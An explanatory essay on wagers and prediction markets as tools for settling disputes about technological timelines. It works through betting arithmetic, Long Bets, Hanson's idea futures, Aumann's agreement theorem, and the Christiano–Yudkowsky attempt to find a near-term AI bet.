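# Bets and prediction markets as a way to settle disagreements about technological timelines

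## What it means to bet on a technological forecast

A technological timeline is an estimate of the arrival date of a technology such as practical fusion power, pilotless airliners, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Informed people can disagree by decades about the same technology, and arguing often doesn't change their minds because the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet. Some of them bet instead, writing down an event and a date and putting up money that the side that turns out to be wrong will lose. Others look to a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, and treat a contract's price as a rough probability that the event will happen.

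Both habits are common in the debate about AI but predate it. According to *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), the earliest scientific wager on record was about a timeline. In 1600 the astronomer Johannes Kepler bet a rival that he could derive a formula for the orbit of Mars in eight days, but it took him five years.

### One bet, taken apart

Suppose Nora expects driverless lorries on European roads within a few years and Tom does not. After some haggling, they sign this sentence: "By 31 December 2030, a company will have carried paid freight at least 100 kilometres on public roads in Germany in a lorry with nobody on board." Nora puts up $100 on yes and Tom puts up $300 on no. They hand the money to Ines, a transport journalist they both trust, who will also judge the bet.

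Each of those sums is a stake, the money a party loses if the bet goes against them. Tom is Nora's counterparty, the person on the other side of the bet, and she is his. If they had kept the money themselves, each would have run a counterparty risk, the chance that the loser does not pay. The signed sentence contains the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who has won. To write it, Nora and Tom had to operationalize the claim that "driverless lorries are coming", which means replacing a vague statement with an event that somebody can check by a date. The result rarely covers every case. Theirs does not cover a lorry that a person in an office steers by radio, so if one appears in 2029, Ines will have to decide whether it counts.

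The odds are the ratio of the stakes, here 3 to 1 against the lorry. If the event has probability *p*, Nora wins $300 with probability *p* and loses $100 with probability 1 − *p*. Her average gain is 300*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 400*p* − 100 dollars, which is zero when *p* is 25%. This is the bet's implied probability, at which the terms are fair to both sides. It equals the stake on yes divided by the whole pot, or 100/400. If Nora thinks the chance is 40% and Tom thinks it is 10%, each expects to gain $60 on average, though they cannot both be right.

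### Four forms

Nora and Tom have a private bet, which is a bet between two named people, who can choose any odds and any order of payment. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes an unusual example. Bryan Caplan, an economist who dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, paid Greg Colburn $250 up front. Colburn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still people on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. The drawback of being free to set such terms is that Caplan has to trust Colburn to pay.

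A standing offer is open to anyone who accepts the terms. In May 2006, according to the Long Now Foundation's *How Warren Buffett Won His Multi-Million Dollar Long Bet*, the investor Warren Buffett said he would bet anyone $500,000 that an index fund, which follows the stock market, would beat a collection of hedge funds over ten years. Nobody accepted for more than a year. An open offer also risks adverse selection, because the people most likely to accept are those who know something the offerer does not. Other offers are made to a specific person. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer challenged a fellow writer to a bet on what AI would change in three years.

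The third form is a charity wager that the bettors register with an outside body. The main registry is Long Bets, which Stewart Brand, a writer and entrepreneur, and Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, launched in 2002. They launched it under the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. Brand proposed it in a May 2001 email, after two acquaintances had almost bet on when electric cars would become the norm. One said 10 to 20 years, and the other said 15 to 25.

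To start a Long Bet, someone pays $50 to publish a prediction with an argument and an end date at least two years away. A challenger may then offer a counterargument, and if the predictor accepts the challenge and they agree on stakes, the prediction becomes a bet. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* sets a minimum of $200 a side, down from $1,000 at launch. Both sides pay immediately, as a donation, and the foundation invests the money. It keeps half of the growth for running costs and gives the rest, along with the stakes, to the winner's chosen charity. Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet* explains the charity rule as a way around the laws against wagering. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive at the end and agree.

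Long Bets also requires even odds, so every bet on the site has an implied probability of 50%, whatever the two sides believe. Buffett's offer ended up there after Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners accepted it in 2007. Kelly reports that Buffett gave the index fund he backed a 60% chance of winning, while Protégé put its own chance at 85%, which left the index fund 15%. Even odds worked because 50% fell between the two estimates. Had Protégé given the index fund a 55% chance, the two would still have disagreed, but Protégé would have expected to lose at the only odds Long Bets allows.

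The other weakness is the low return on the stakes. The independent writer Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, worked out in 2017 how sure a bettor must be before a Long Bet raises more for charity than holding the stake in shares and donating it later. He assumed annual returns of 3% for the foundation's fund, after its cut, and 7% for shares. Over *t* years, a bettor with probability *p* of winning does better with the bet only if 2*p* × 1.03^*t* is greater than 1.07^*t*. For a two-year bet *p* must exceed 54%, and for a ten-year bet 73%. Beyond about 18 years, even a bettor who is certain to win would raise more by holding shares. The 3% is a guess, but it is hard to dispute that the fund returns less than shares. The blogger jefftk, in *Long Term Bets*, put the foundation's cut at 41% of the money for a 30-year bet, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return.

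The site gets little use. Gwern counted 29 registered bets in its first fifteen years, against about 207 outstanding predictions, and recommended winding it down. It looks like a poor way to raise money, but its record of judging bets is better, since Gwern knew of no complaints about the nine or so that had finished by then.

In the fourth form, the prediction market, a bettor doesn't need to find a particular opponent. The economist Robin Hanson explains how this works in *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), written before such markets were common. In his example, John and Mary bet $5 each on whether it will rain on Monday, and a third party holds the $10. Hanson then replaces the third party with a bank that sells a pair of coupons for $10. One coupon pays $10 if it rains and the other pays $10 if it does not, so the bank takes no risk. Mary buys the pair, keeps "no rain" and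 sells "rain" for $5 to anyone who wants it, which leaves her in the same position as her bet with John. Once many people trade the coupons, they have a market price. If the "rain" coupon sells for $3.20, the implied probability of rain is 32%. A holder who changes her mind can sell before Monday.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus also display a probability that changes over time, but their users don't bet money against an opponent, so no money is tied up for decades. Users submit their own probabilities, the site combines them, and it awards or deducts points when the answer is known. Users who forecast wrongly also lose some reputation. Manifold falls in between, because it works like a market but its users trade play money.

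The first wager on Long Bets has also become a question on Metaculus and Manifold. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000, at even odds, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a machine tries to convince judges in written conversation that it is the human. Even odds imply a probability of 50%. Barnett (2020) posed the same wager on Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and the forecast from 525 forecasters was 85% in October 2025. The price on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was 60% in July 2025.

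These three figures measure different things. The 50% comes from the site's rules and doesn't reflect what either bettor believed. By Kelly's account, Kurzweil was certain of success and Kapor was sure that no machine would come close. The other two figures are three months apart, and the Manifold question resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so its traders are partly forecasting what the foundation will announce.

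### Idea futures

Hanson was trying to address a problem in academia, not to help people settle private arguments. Academia, in his view, rewards researchers "for telling a good story, rather than for being right". Peer reviewers risk nothing when they pass judgement, and an outsider who is proved right decades later gains little. When a scientific question becomes political, he argued, the press seeks out the scientists most given to hyperbole and the public loses sight of what most experts think. He proposed a betting market on every disputed question of any importance, with the odds published in newspapers and treated as the current consensus. He called this "idea futures", after the futures markets in which traders bet on next season's price of corn. In *Idea Futures*, a 1996 web page, he dates the idea to the autumn of 1988 and acknowledges several earlier authors with similar ones.

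The 1990 paper describes how such a market would work. An author writes a claim, a judging organization agrees to rule on it at some date, banks issue the paired coupons, and a clearinghouse matches buyers with sellers. The judges can rule partly in favour of a claim. If they find 98% in favour, its coupons pay 98% of their face value. The judges' fee comes out of the money staked, so traders have a reason to sell before the judging date once opinions have converged.

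Hanson proposed gambling the pot when it is too small to pay a judge. Suppose John and Mary's $10 can yield at most $1 for judging, but the judge charges $5. The organizers gamble the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, the larger pot can cover the $5 fee. If they lose, the coupons are worthless and the bet doesn't need to be judged.

Hanson also wanted funders to use such markets to buy research. In his invented example, a foundation spends millions subsidizing bets on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A laboratory spends about $300,000 to find out that a high mass is very unlikely. It quietly bets against a high mass while the market price still implies a 4% chance, publishes its result, and sells when the price has fallen to 0.7%, gaining $400,000. The example depends on liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much. At those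 prices the laboratory makes two or three cents on each dollar it puts in, so it would need to buy roughly $15 million worth of contracts, yet its purchases move the price by only 1.5 percentage points. Few scientific questions could attract such a liquid market without a very generous sponsor.

The idea was first tried as a game on the Foresight Exchange, a website where users wrote their own claims and bet play money on them. By 1996 it had over 1,500 players and more than 200 questions. Hanson blamed the law for the lack of anything larger, because as far as he knew, betting on such questions was legal only in Britain. Scientists later tried the idea on their own work. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) reports that a colleague pointed the economist Anna Dreber to Hanson's paper, after which economists in Stockholm set up a market for betting on which psychology studies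 would fail to replicate. Commercial prediction markets are now large, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* complains that sports betting crowds out questions such as whether scaling up today's AI will lead to AGI.

Hanson also wrote in his paper that anyone who disputes the consensus should expect others to ask how much money they have bet on their view. Economists were already moving toward this norm. The best-known example is Julian Simon's bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the price of metals, and public bets became something of a custom among a circle of economist bloggers that included Hanson and Caplan. The custom spread from there to online forums where people argue about AI. LessWrong's *Betting*, a reference page on one of those forums, calls betting on one's beliefs "rationally virtuous" and cites Caplan's view, which others dispute, that scholars should also be expected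 to bet.

### What the bettors hope for

The case for betting on technological forecasts is that a bettor has to state a precise claim, exaggeration costs money, and the bet leaves a record.

Kurzweil and Kapor could have argued for decades about whether "machines will reach human-level intelligence" because the phrase is vague. To bet on it, they had to agree that the human in the test cannot have neural implants, that the computer cannot contain biological neurons, and that the machine can invent a life story. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) also sets out rules for running the contest, which includes interviews and a vote by judges.

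The second effect follows from arithmetic. Someone who announces that a breakthrough is nearly certain, but privately gives it a 30% chance, loses $40 on average by accepting an even bet of $100. LessWrong's page gives the general rule that people should either take a bet that looks profitable on their stated beliefs or revise those beliefs, with exceptions such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. How much the penalty matters depends on the bettor. Buffett was worth tens of billions of dollars, so the $320,000 each side first put in cannot have mattered much to him. He and Protégé also risked their reputations, which is probably the larger part of the penalty for well-known bettors.

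Someone has to preserve the record of bets. Employees at Bell Labs, the American research laboratory, wrote their wagers in a book for several decades, but it disappeared in 1990 and there was no copy. Long Bets publishes everything, including predictions that nobody challenged, so Gwern was able to judge the expired ones. Excluding the hardest to judge, he found more than three false predictions for every true one, even though each predictor had paid $50 to publish under their own name.

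## How a disagreement becomes odds, and what a bet says about belief

Nora and Tom settled on odds of 3 to 1, but many other odds would have suited them both. Suppose Tom sells Nora a contract that pays $1 if a driverless lorry makes the trip by the end of 2030. Given their estimates, the contract is worth 40 cents to Nora and 10 cents to Tom. At a price of *q* cents, she expects to gain 40 − *q* cents and he expects to gain *q* − 10, so both expect to profit at any price between 10 and 40 cents. Their expected gains always add up to 30 cents, the gap between their estimates, and the price determines only how they split it. At 25 cents, which is equivalent to odds of 3 to 1, each expects to gain 15 cents.

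That split gives each of them the same expected gain in cents, but not the same return on the stake. Nora risks 25 cents for an expected return of 60%, while Tom risks 75 cents for an expected return of 20%. If they wanted equal returns, they would trade at about 31 cents, where each expects to gain 30%. The price depends partly on bargaining. Someone who hears only that the odds were 3 to 1 can tell that Nora puts the chance above 25% and Tom puts it below, but not how far apart they are.

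### What the result should teach an onlooker

Suppose Ines, who holds the money, has no idea which of the two forecasts to trust and starts by putting 50% on each. Nora gave a 40% chance that a lorry would make the trip, and Tom gave 10%. If a lorry makes the trip, the ratio of those probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, favours Nora's forecast by 4 to 1, so Ines should now put 80% on Nora's and 20% on Tom's. If no lorry makes the trip, Tom gave that outcome 90% and Nora gave it 60%. That favours Tom's forecast by only 1.5 to 1, so Ines should put 60% on it.

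Nora's loss would be weak evidence against her, because she thought she would probably lose. Tom would need to win four bets like this one to outweigh a single loss. If Nora had said 95%, one loss would count against her by 18 to 1. In arguments about timelines, a sceptic often bets against someone who thinks an early date is possible but not likely. The sceptic will usually win these bets, and each win should change few people's minds.

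This calculation doesn't depend on the amount of money at stake, or on the odds if the bettors have stated their probabilities. Usually they haven't, and then the odds at least set a limit on what each side believed.

Caplan accepts that one bet proves little. In *What a Bet Shows*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he compares a bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a ranking, and cites his own record of 14 wins out of 14. How impressive that record is depends on how uncertain the bets were. A bettor with a 50% chance of winning each bet has one chance in 16,384 of winning all 14, while one with a 95% chance of winning each has about an even chance of doing so. The economist Scott Sumner, who admires Caplan's record, thinks that many of the bets were lopsided because his opponents had taken foolish positions. Beating them at odds they thought fair shows better judgement than theirs,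 but not necessarily better than most people's.

### How much to stake

The usual mathematical answer is the Kelly rule, after John Kelly of Bell Labs (not the Kevin Kelly of Long Bets). It gives the fraction of a bankroll, the money a person has available for betting, that makes the bankroll grow fastest over a long series of bets. If a bettor has probability *p* of winning, and a win pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked, the best fraction *f* is the one that maximizes

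*p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

which works out as *f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. Nora has a 40% chance of winning $3 per dollar, so she should stake 0.4 − 0.6/3, or 20% of her bankroll. Tom has a 90% chance of winning a third of a dollar per dollar, so he should stake 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 60% of his. If each has $10,000, that means $2,000 from Nora and $6,000 from Tom, which is exactly the ratio that the odds require. With equal bankrolls this happens only at the midpoint between their estimates, which is one good argument for splitting the difference.

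Hardly anyone bets on this scale. On the economics website Econlib (2012), David Henderson describes a bet with his fellow economist Bob Murphy, in which each staked $500 on whether annual US inflation would reach 10% within about three years. When Caplan boasted in Econlib (2016) about his willingness to bet, a reader pointed out that Caplan had recently staked about $100 on a question that would take five years to settle.

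There are good reasons for the difference. The Kelly rule assumes that the bettor's probability is correct, and someone who overestimates her advantage will stake too much. If Nora takes Tom's disagreement as a reason to lower her estimate to 30%, her Kelly stake falls from 20% of her bankroll to under 7%. The rule also assumes that she can soon bet the money again, but a bet on a technology can tie it up for years, and the loser might not pay. She also can't stake more than her opponent will match.

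As a result, the size of a stake is a poor guide to confidence. Suppose someone with $100,000 stakes $100 on the lorry at Nora's odds. If she is following the Kelly rule, she puts the chance at 25.1%, barely above the price. But she could just as easily put it at 40% or 90% and not want to risk more on a lorry.

### Offers that miss their target

Offering someone a bet tests their claim only if the claim implies that the bet is a good one for them. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by some date may sound alarming to a sceptic, who responds by offering an even bet against it. But both think the chance is below 50%, so at even odds both would want to bet against AGI. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's offer to people who expected AGI soon had this problem. To test the 30% claim, the sceptic would have to offer odds better than 7 to 3.

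Before the 2012 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning. Joe Scarborough, a television host, called Silver a joke and said the race was 50-50. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* reports that Silver offered to bet Scarborough $1,000, later $2,000, that Obama would win, with the money going to the Red Cross. The odds were apparently even. If so, Silver could expect to come out $472 ahead on the first offer, but Scarborough could expect only to break even if he believed the race was 50-50. To give Scarborough a reason to accept, Silver needed to offer about $1,600 against Scarborough's $1,000, which was still a good bet by Silver's forecast.

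An offer can also be about the wrong event. In March 2009 the economist Greg Mankiw doubted the Obama administration's forecast that the US economy would be 15.6% larger in 2013 than in 2008. The economist Paul Krugman accused him of being deliberately obtuse, so Mankiw invited him to bet that the economy would grow that much. Krugman didn't take the bet, and a reader of Econlib (2009) concluded that he probably lacked confidence in his position. The economist Barkley Rosser disagreed in a comment on Caplan's post (Econlib, 2009). He noted that Krugman had been saying the government's stimulus was too small, and so had little reason to expect the economy to do as well as the government forecast. Another reader replied that the bet was fair because the quarrel had been about the growth forecast from the start. Krugman could have ended the confusion by naming a lower growth figure he would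 bet on.

Someone may turn down a bet at odds they consider favorable because they can get better odds elsewhere. A reader of Econlib (2013) gave the example of someone who expected Mitt Romney to beat Obama. That person should have refused an even bet, because the prediction market Intrade offered a larger payout on the same result.

### Is there a duty to bet?

When the *New York Times* public editor criticized Silver for his offer to bet, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012) that a false or inflated claim costs more to bet on than an honest one, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He wanted the newspaper to require its pundits to bet. Under his proposal, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, the *Times* would bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choosing his side at random and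 not telling him which until after the election.

Under this plan Silver would have no reason to favour either candidate, but his incentive to be accurate would be weaker than it looks. Because the paper picks his side of the bet at random, his average gain is zero whatever he forecasts. If the payout is fixed, giving a forecast he doesn't believe only makes him expect larger swings in his pay, so the plan encourages accuracy only if he dislikes risk.

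In a later post on Marginal Revolution (2013), Tabarrok added that the tax reduces careless claims, because people who might have to bet speak more precisely. Caplan went further, writing on Econlib in 2016, "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves." Several readers drew on their own experience to defend him. One had found it nearly impossible to get people to stake even $10 at 10 to 1 on something they had just called certain.

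Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the Marginal Revolution blog with Tabarrok, objects that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. In his post *Must you bet your views?* (2009), he imagines hundreds of readers challenging him on hundreds of topics and asks why he can't turn them all down, if only to save time. Caplan answers, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that the burden falls on people who think out loud and then won't back down when criticized. Anyone can avoid it by retracting the claim.

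But retracting a claim also has a downside if the idea was worth hearing. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, broadly agrees with Tabarrok but worries that people will repeat conventional views so that nobody challenges them to bet. Some badly supported claims turn out to be true, and society finds the true ones partly because people make so many badly supported claims. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Cheap Talk* (2009), wants pundits who advocate wars to answer for their mistakes, but he also values commentators for new ways of looking at things.

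A reader quoted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, argued that even bets put anyone with an unlikely idea at a disadvantage, whereas a prediction market pays more for being right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose a researcher gives an odd theory a 10% chance and her colleagues give it 1%. At even odds, she expects to lose 80 cents per dollar staked. If she can pay 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the theory is right, she expects to double her money on average. A norm of naming the odds one would accept would therefore discourage new ideas much less than a norm of accepting challenges at even money.

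#### Hedging

The economics blogger Noah Smith disputed Tabarrok's slogan on different grounds. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) describes his bet with the economist Brad DeLong, in which Smith bet that US inflation would go above 5% by July 2015. DeLong gave him 50 to 1, with pizza dinners as the stakes. Taken alone, the bet implies that Smith put the chance above 2%. But he had also taken the other side with Patrick Chovanec, giving him only 25 to 1. If inflation stayed low, Smith would lose one dinner and win one. If it went above 5%, he would win 50 and owe 25.

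His two bets therefore revealed nothing about what he expected, as long as they had the same terms. DeLong's full wording, in Equitable Growth's *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!* (2014), also required unemployment to average at least 6% over the same year. If Chovanec's bet had no such condition, Smith could have owed 25 dinners without winning any.

The same problem arises whenever the event matters to a bettor for other reasons. Suppose a lorry driver thinks there is only a 15% chance of driverless lorries by 2030, but would lose his job if they came. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to him after losing his job, he could reasonably pay up to 26 cents for Nora's contract. He would therefore take her side of the bet at 25 cents, although his estimate is closer to Tom's. Readers of the forum thread *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* gave the example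 of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. If they did not exist, the winnings would be some consolation for years of wasted work.

Cowen concludes that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". Someone's investments, career and marriage are much larger commitments than a $100 bet, which he compares to supporting a sports team. Tabarrok points out that there are far more possible futures than assets, so nobody's portfolio can express a view on most questions. A bet often creates an asset for a question that had none.

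In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, on Bet On It, Caplan argues that people think about one thing at a time, so someone betting on inflation is probably thinking about inflation, whatever is in their pension fund. In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, on the same site, he explains that a person who expects unemployment to fall to 4% may have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect that expectation. The forecast is still worth betting on against someone who rejects it.

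Caplan and Tabarrok have the stronger argument when stakes are small, because a $100 bet is useless as insurance against losing a career. Cowen's point about posturing is harder to answer. Smith says he made the bet with DeLong largely to publicize how low inflation was and to have an excuse for pizza, and that he took the opposite bet so he could write about it.

#### Distaste and fear of loss

Some people don't want to bet. Sumner explained why he doesn't on Econlib in December 2024. Small winnings mean nothing to him, he feels bad when a friend loses, and he doesn't want to chase strangers for payment. A large bet would put his wife's money at risk as well as his own. He also dislikes what he calls the cult of prediction. He thinks economists should be judging policies, and that much of what they compete to forecast can't be forecast.

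His own case shows that refusing to bet can be weak evidence of what someone believes. He gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning the 2024 election when betting markets had him at 60% to 65%. At a price of 62.5 cents, a $10,000 stake would have had an expected gain of $2,000 if his estimate was right, with a 25% chance of losing the whole stake. He published the estimate and didn't bet. One reader replied that small bets between friends are still worth making, because negotiating the terms often reveals that the two sides don't disagree.

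Risk aversion is a good reason to refuse a large bet but not a small one. Even someone who limits her stakes by following the Kelly rule gains from a small enough bet at a favourable price. A person who owns shares but calls a $10 bet too risky probably has another reason for refusing. Another of Caplan's readers argued that anyone who isn't confident enough to risk a little money on a claim shouldn't demand that the government restrict other people's freedom because of it. That is a fair challenge to someone campaigning for a policy, but it doesn't apply to people who refuse on religious grounds or because they are recovering from a gambling addiction.

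### Why would rational people bet at all?

Tom's offer to sell Nora the contract for 25 cents should itself make her reconsider its value, since he presumably has some reason to think it is worth less. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann worked out the consequences of this kind of reasoning.

Aumann's theorem is about two people with the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something different and arrives at a new probability for an event, called a posterior. The posteriors are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if the posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

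The proof starts by supposing it is common knowledge that Nora's posterior is 40% and Tom's is 10%. There is a smallest set of possible situations that they commonly know to include the real one. This set can be divided into groups by what Nora might have learned. Her posterior must be 40% in every group, or it would not be common knowledge, so the event's probability averaged over the whole set is also 40%. Dividing the same set by what Tom might have learned gives 10%. But Nora and Tom share a prior, so the event can have only one probability given that set, and their posteriors can't differ.

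Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin whose bias neither person knows. Each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but by Aumann's result they will keep revising until they agree.

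Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the argument to trade in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). They considered traders who dislike risk and have already made every exchange that benefits them all. If these traders then receive private information, they still won't agree to trade further, provided they are rational and this is common knowledge. *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade* attributes the refusal to adverse selection. A buyer knows that the seller profits only at the buyer's expense, and so has to ask what the seller knows. On Marginal Revolution in 2009, Cowen used a related argument against betting, suggesting that an offer to bet may signal that the offerer is relying on private information.

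People do bet, so some of the conditions must fail. Bettors may enjoy betting or be hedging, in which case both sides can benefit. They may also start from different priors. Aumann thought that persistent disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against shared priors, but he noted that each might instead think the other makes systematic errors of reasoning.

Most timeline disputes look like one of these last two cases. Nora and Tom have read the same articles about driverless lorries, and neither has secret test results. If they explain their reasons and still want to bet, at least one of them must think the other is weighing the evidence badly. So it makes sense for both sides to exchange reasons before betting. If Nora comes down to 30% and Tom goes up to 20%, they can still bet at 25 cents, but each now expects to gain only 5 cents. If they both reach 25%, they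 have settled the disagreement without a bet.

### What acceptance and refusal reveal

Accepting a bet reveals only an upper or lower limit on the probability someone assigns to an outcome. If Nora pays Tom 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and she isn't hedging, isn't betting for fun and trusts Tom to pay, then she thinks the chance is above 25%. Her estimate could be 26% or 99%. Tom could find out more by raising the price until she stops buying.

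A refusal to bet is more ambiguous than an acceptance. Caplan thinks that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. But he also complained, in a tweet that appears in a 2013 Econlib post, that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth". If almost everyone refuses, a refusal is little help in telling sincere people from insincere ones. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of people who believe their claims would accept a fair offer, and only 5% of people who are exaggerating would. An acceptance then favours sincerity by 6 to 1, while a refusal favours exaggeration by only 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. A refusal will be weak evidence as long as most sincere people also turn bets down.

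Refusing a bet is stronger evidence that someone doubts their own claim when the claim is extreme and the terms are generous. Someone who says that AGI is certain within five years, and who bets on other things, has little excuse for refusing a $10 bet at 10 to 1 from a friend. But someone who gives it a 30% chance would expect to lose money on an even-money bet, so turning one down is consistent with that belief. A counteroffer is the most informative reply to an unsuitable offer because it shows what odds or event the person would bet on.

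## Finding a near-term question on which opponents differ

A counteroffer needs an event to which the two sides give different odds, and people who disagree completely about the long run sometimes can't find one in the near term. Suppose Nora thinks driverless lorries will take over European freight within five years of the first profitable route, and Tom thinks it will take forty. Both have read about the same pilot projects, so both expect a few more short routes by 2028. If Nora puts the chance of that at 75% and Tom at 70%, new routes would favour her view by only 1.07 to 1. Their odds would differ much more on freight in 2060, but that bet would take decades to settle.

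Opponents often struggle to find a near-term question on which they differ because each has built a theory to fit the present. Someone whose theory was badly wrong about the last few years would probably have changed it, so opponents mostly agree about recent trends and where those trends will go next. They differ about what happens once conditions change, for example when AI can do most of the work of AI research.

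In 2021 and 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent many hours publicly trying to find a near-term question on which they differed. Both work on the risk that advanced AI will escape human control. Christiano is a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They agreed that AI would eventually transform the world but disagreed about how abruptly.

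### Two views of the pace of progress

In September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, argued about how AI would develop in a long written chat. Christiano expected it to develop like semiconductors, aircraft or solar panels. An invention usually starts as a poor prototype with little economic effect. As it becomes valuable, more people work on it, which makes it harder for a small group to find a huge improvement that everyone else has missed. He thought that by the time AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, it would be an enormous industry with fairly predictable progress, and the world economy would already be growing very fast.

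Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew after earlier machines had failed. Nobody could have predicted the date by studying the travel industry. He thought AGI needed at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. He also expected AI to have little effect on world output until it could bypass the human economy altogether. He argued that 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium doesn't produce even 10% of the impact.

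Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, should have surprised people with Christiano's outlook. Christiano replied that few people had put serious effort into Go programs before, so a well-funded team could easily leap ahead. After working through the ratings, he conceded that AlphaGo's successors were about ten years ahead of the old trend, twice his first estimate, but he still didn't think this was much evidence about fields where many people were already competing. He was also tired of hearing that people like him kept being surprised, so he offered to bet on whatever Yudkowsky wanted.

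### The proposals that failed

In a later session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to find such a bet. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks for AI systems) and betting on how many would see scores improve faster than their trends over two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on what counted as breaking a trend. He predicted that if he pointed to a trend that suited his theory, Christiano would adopt it as his own forecast, and he would have to protest, "No that is MY trend". He also expected benchmark trends to continue, partly because developers work to raise the scores.

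Yudkowsky then named some events that would make him think Christiano was right. He would concede a little if a company spent more than $50 billion on a single model, and a lot if one spent $10 trillion or if fairly good programmers ordinarily earned $20 million a year. He acknowledged that these were concessions, not bets. Christiano had never said that such things would happen soon, so he wouldn't lose if they didn't. He even wrote, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), that he didn't foresee many programmers earning over $10 million, or a $10 trillion training run before humanity had already faced the danger from AI.

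A bet on economic growth was closer to the real disagreement, but Yudkowsky could hardly collect on it. Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% a year, caused by automation. Yudkowsky would win early only if the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years. One sign of this would be output growing by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano found it unsatisfying that the bet might not pay out until right before the end.

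Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the economy began sustained growth of 7% a year. Christiano put the chance at one third. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the proof would come first, but he worried about how anyone would decide whether AI had caused the growth. After two more days of messages, Christiano said that an early proof wouldn't surprise him much, which made it useless for telling their views apart.

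The most promising idea was about sudden gains in efficiency. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation improved results more than spending four times as much on computing power, at least in a field where many people were already working. Yudkowsky expected more such innovations. Their example was machine translation. Christiano would count it as significant evidence against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's results within a year using a tenth of the computing power.

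This bet would have tested what they disagreed about, but its terms were very hard to write. They needed a rule for which fields were crowded enough to count. They also needed companies to publish how much computing power their most expensive models used, and to spend money on matching old results cheaply rather than on improving them. Christiano and colleagues ended the session without a bet, though Yudkowsky said he was growing more optimistic about finding one.

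### One question about a mathematics contest

They eventually settled on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems worth 7 points each over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Researchers had already set the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that wins a gold medal. In November 2021, the Metaculus forecast for this happening by 2025 was about 8%, and Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

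Christiano first said 4%. He then went through ten years of past papers and found that contestants could sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, so he raised his estimate to 8%. He kept 4% for a harder feat. In February 2022 Christiano published the final terms:

- **Gold medal:** an AI built before the contest is able to win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano was below 8% and Yudkowsky was above 16%.
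- **Hardest problem:** an AI is able to solve the single hardest problem at one of those contests, under the same conditions. Christiano was below 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no number.

Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was about geometry, or it was about algebra and problem 3 was about combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would count instead. Christiano would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a rule.

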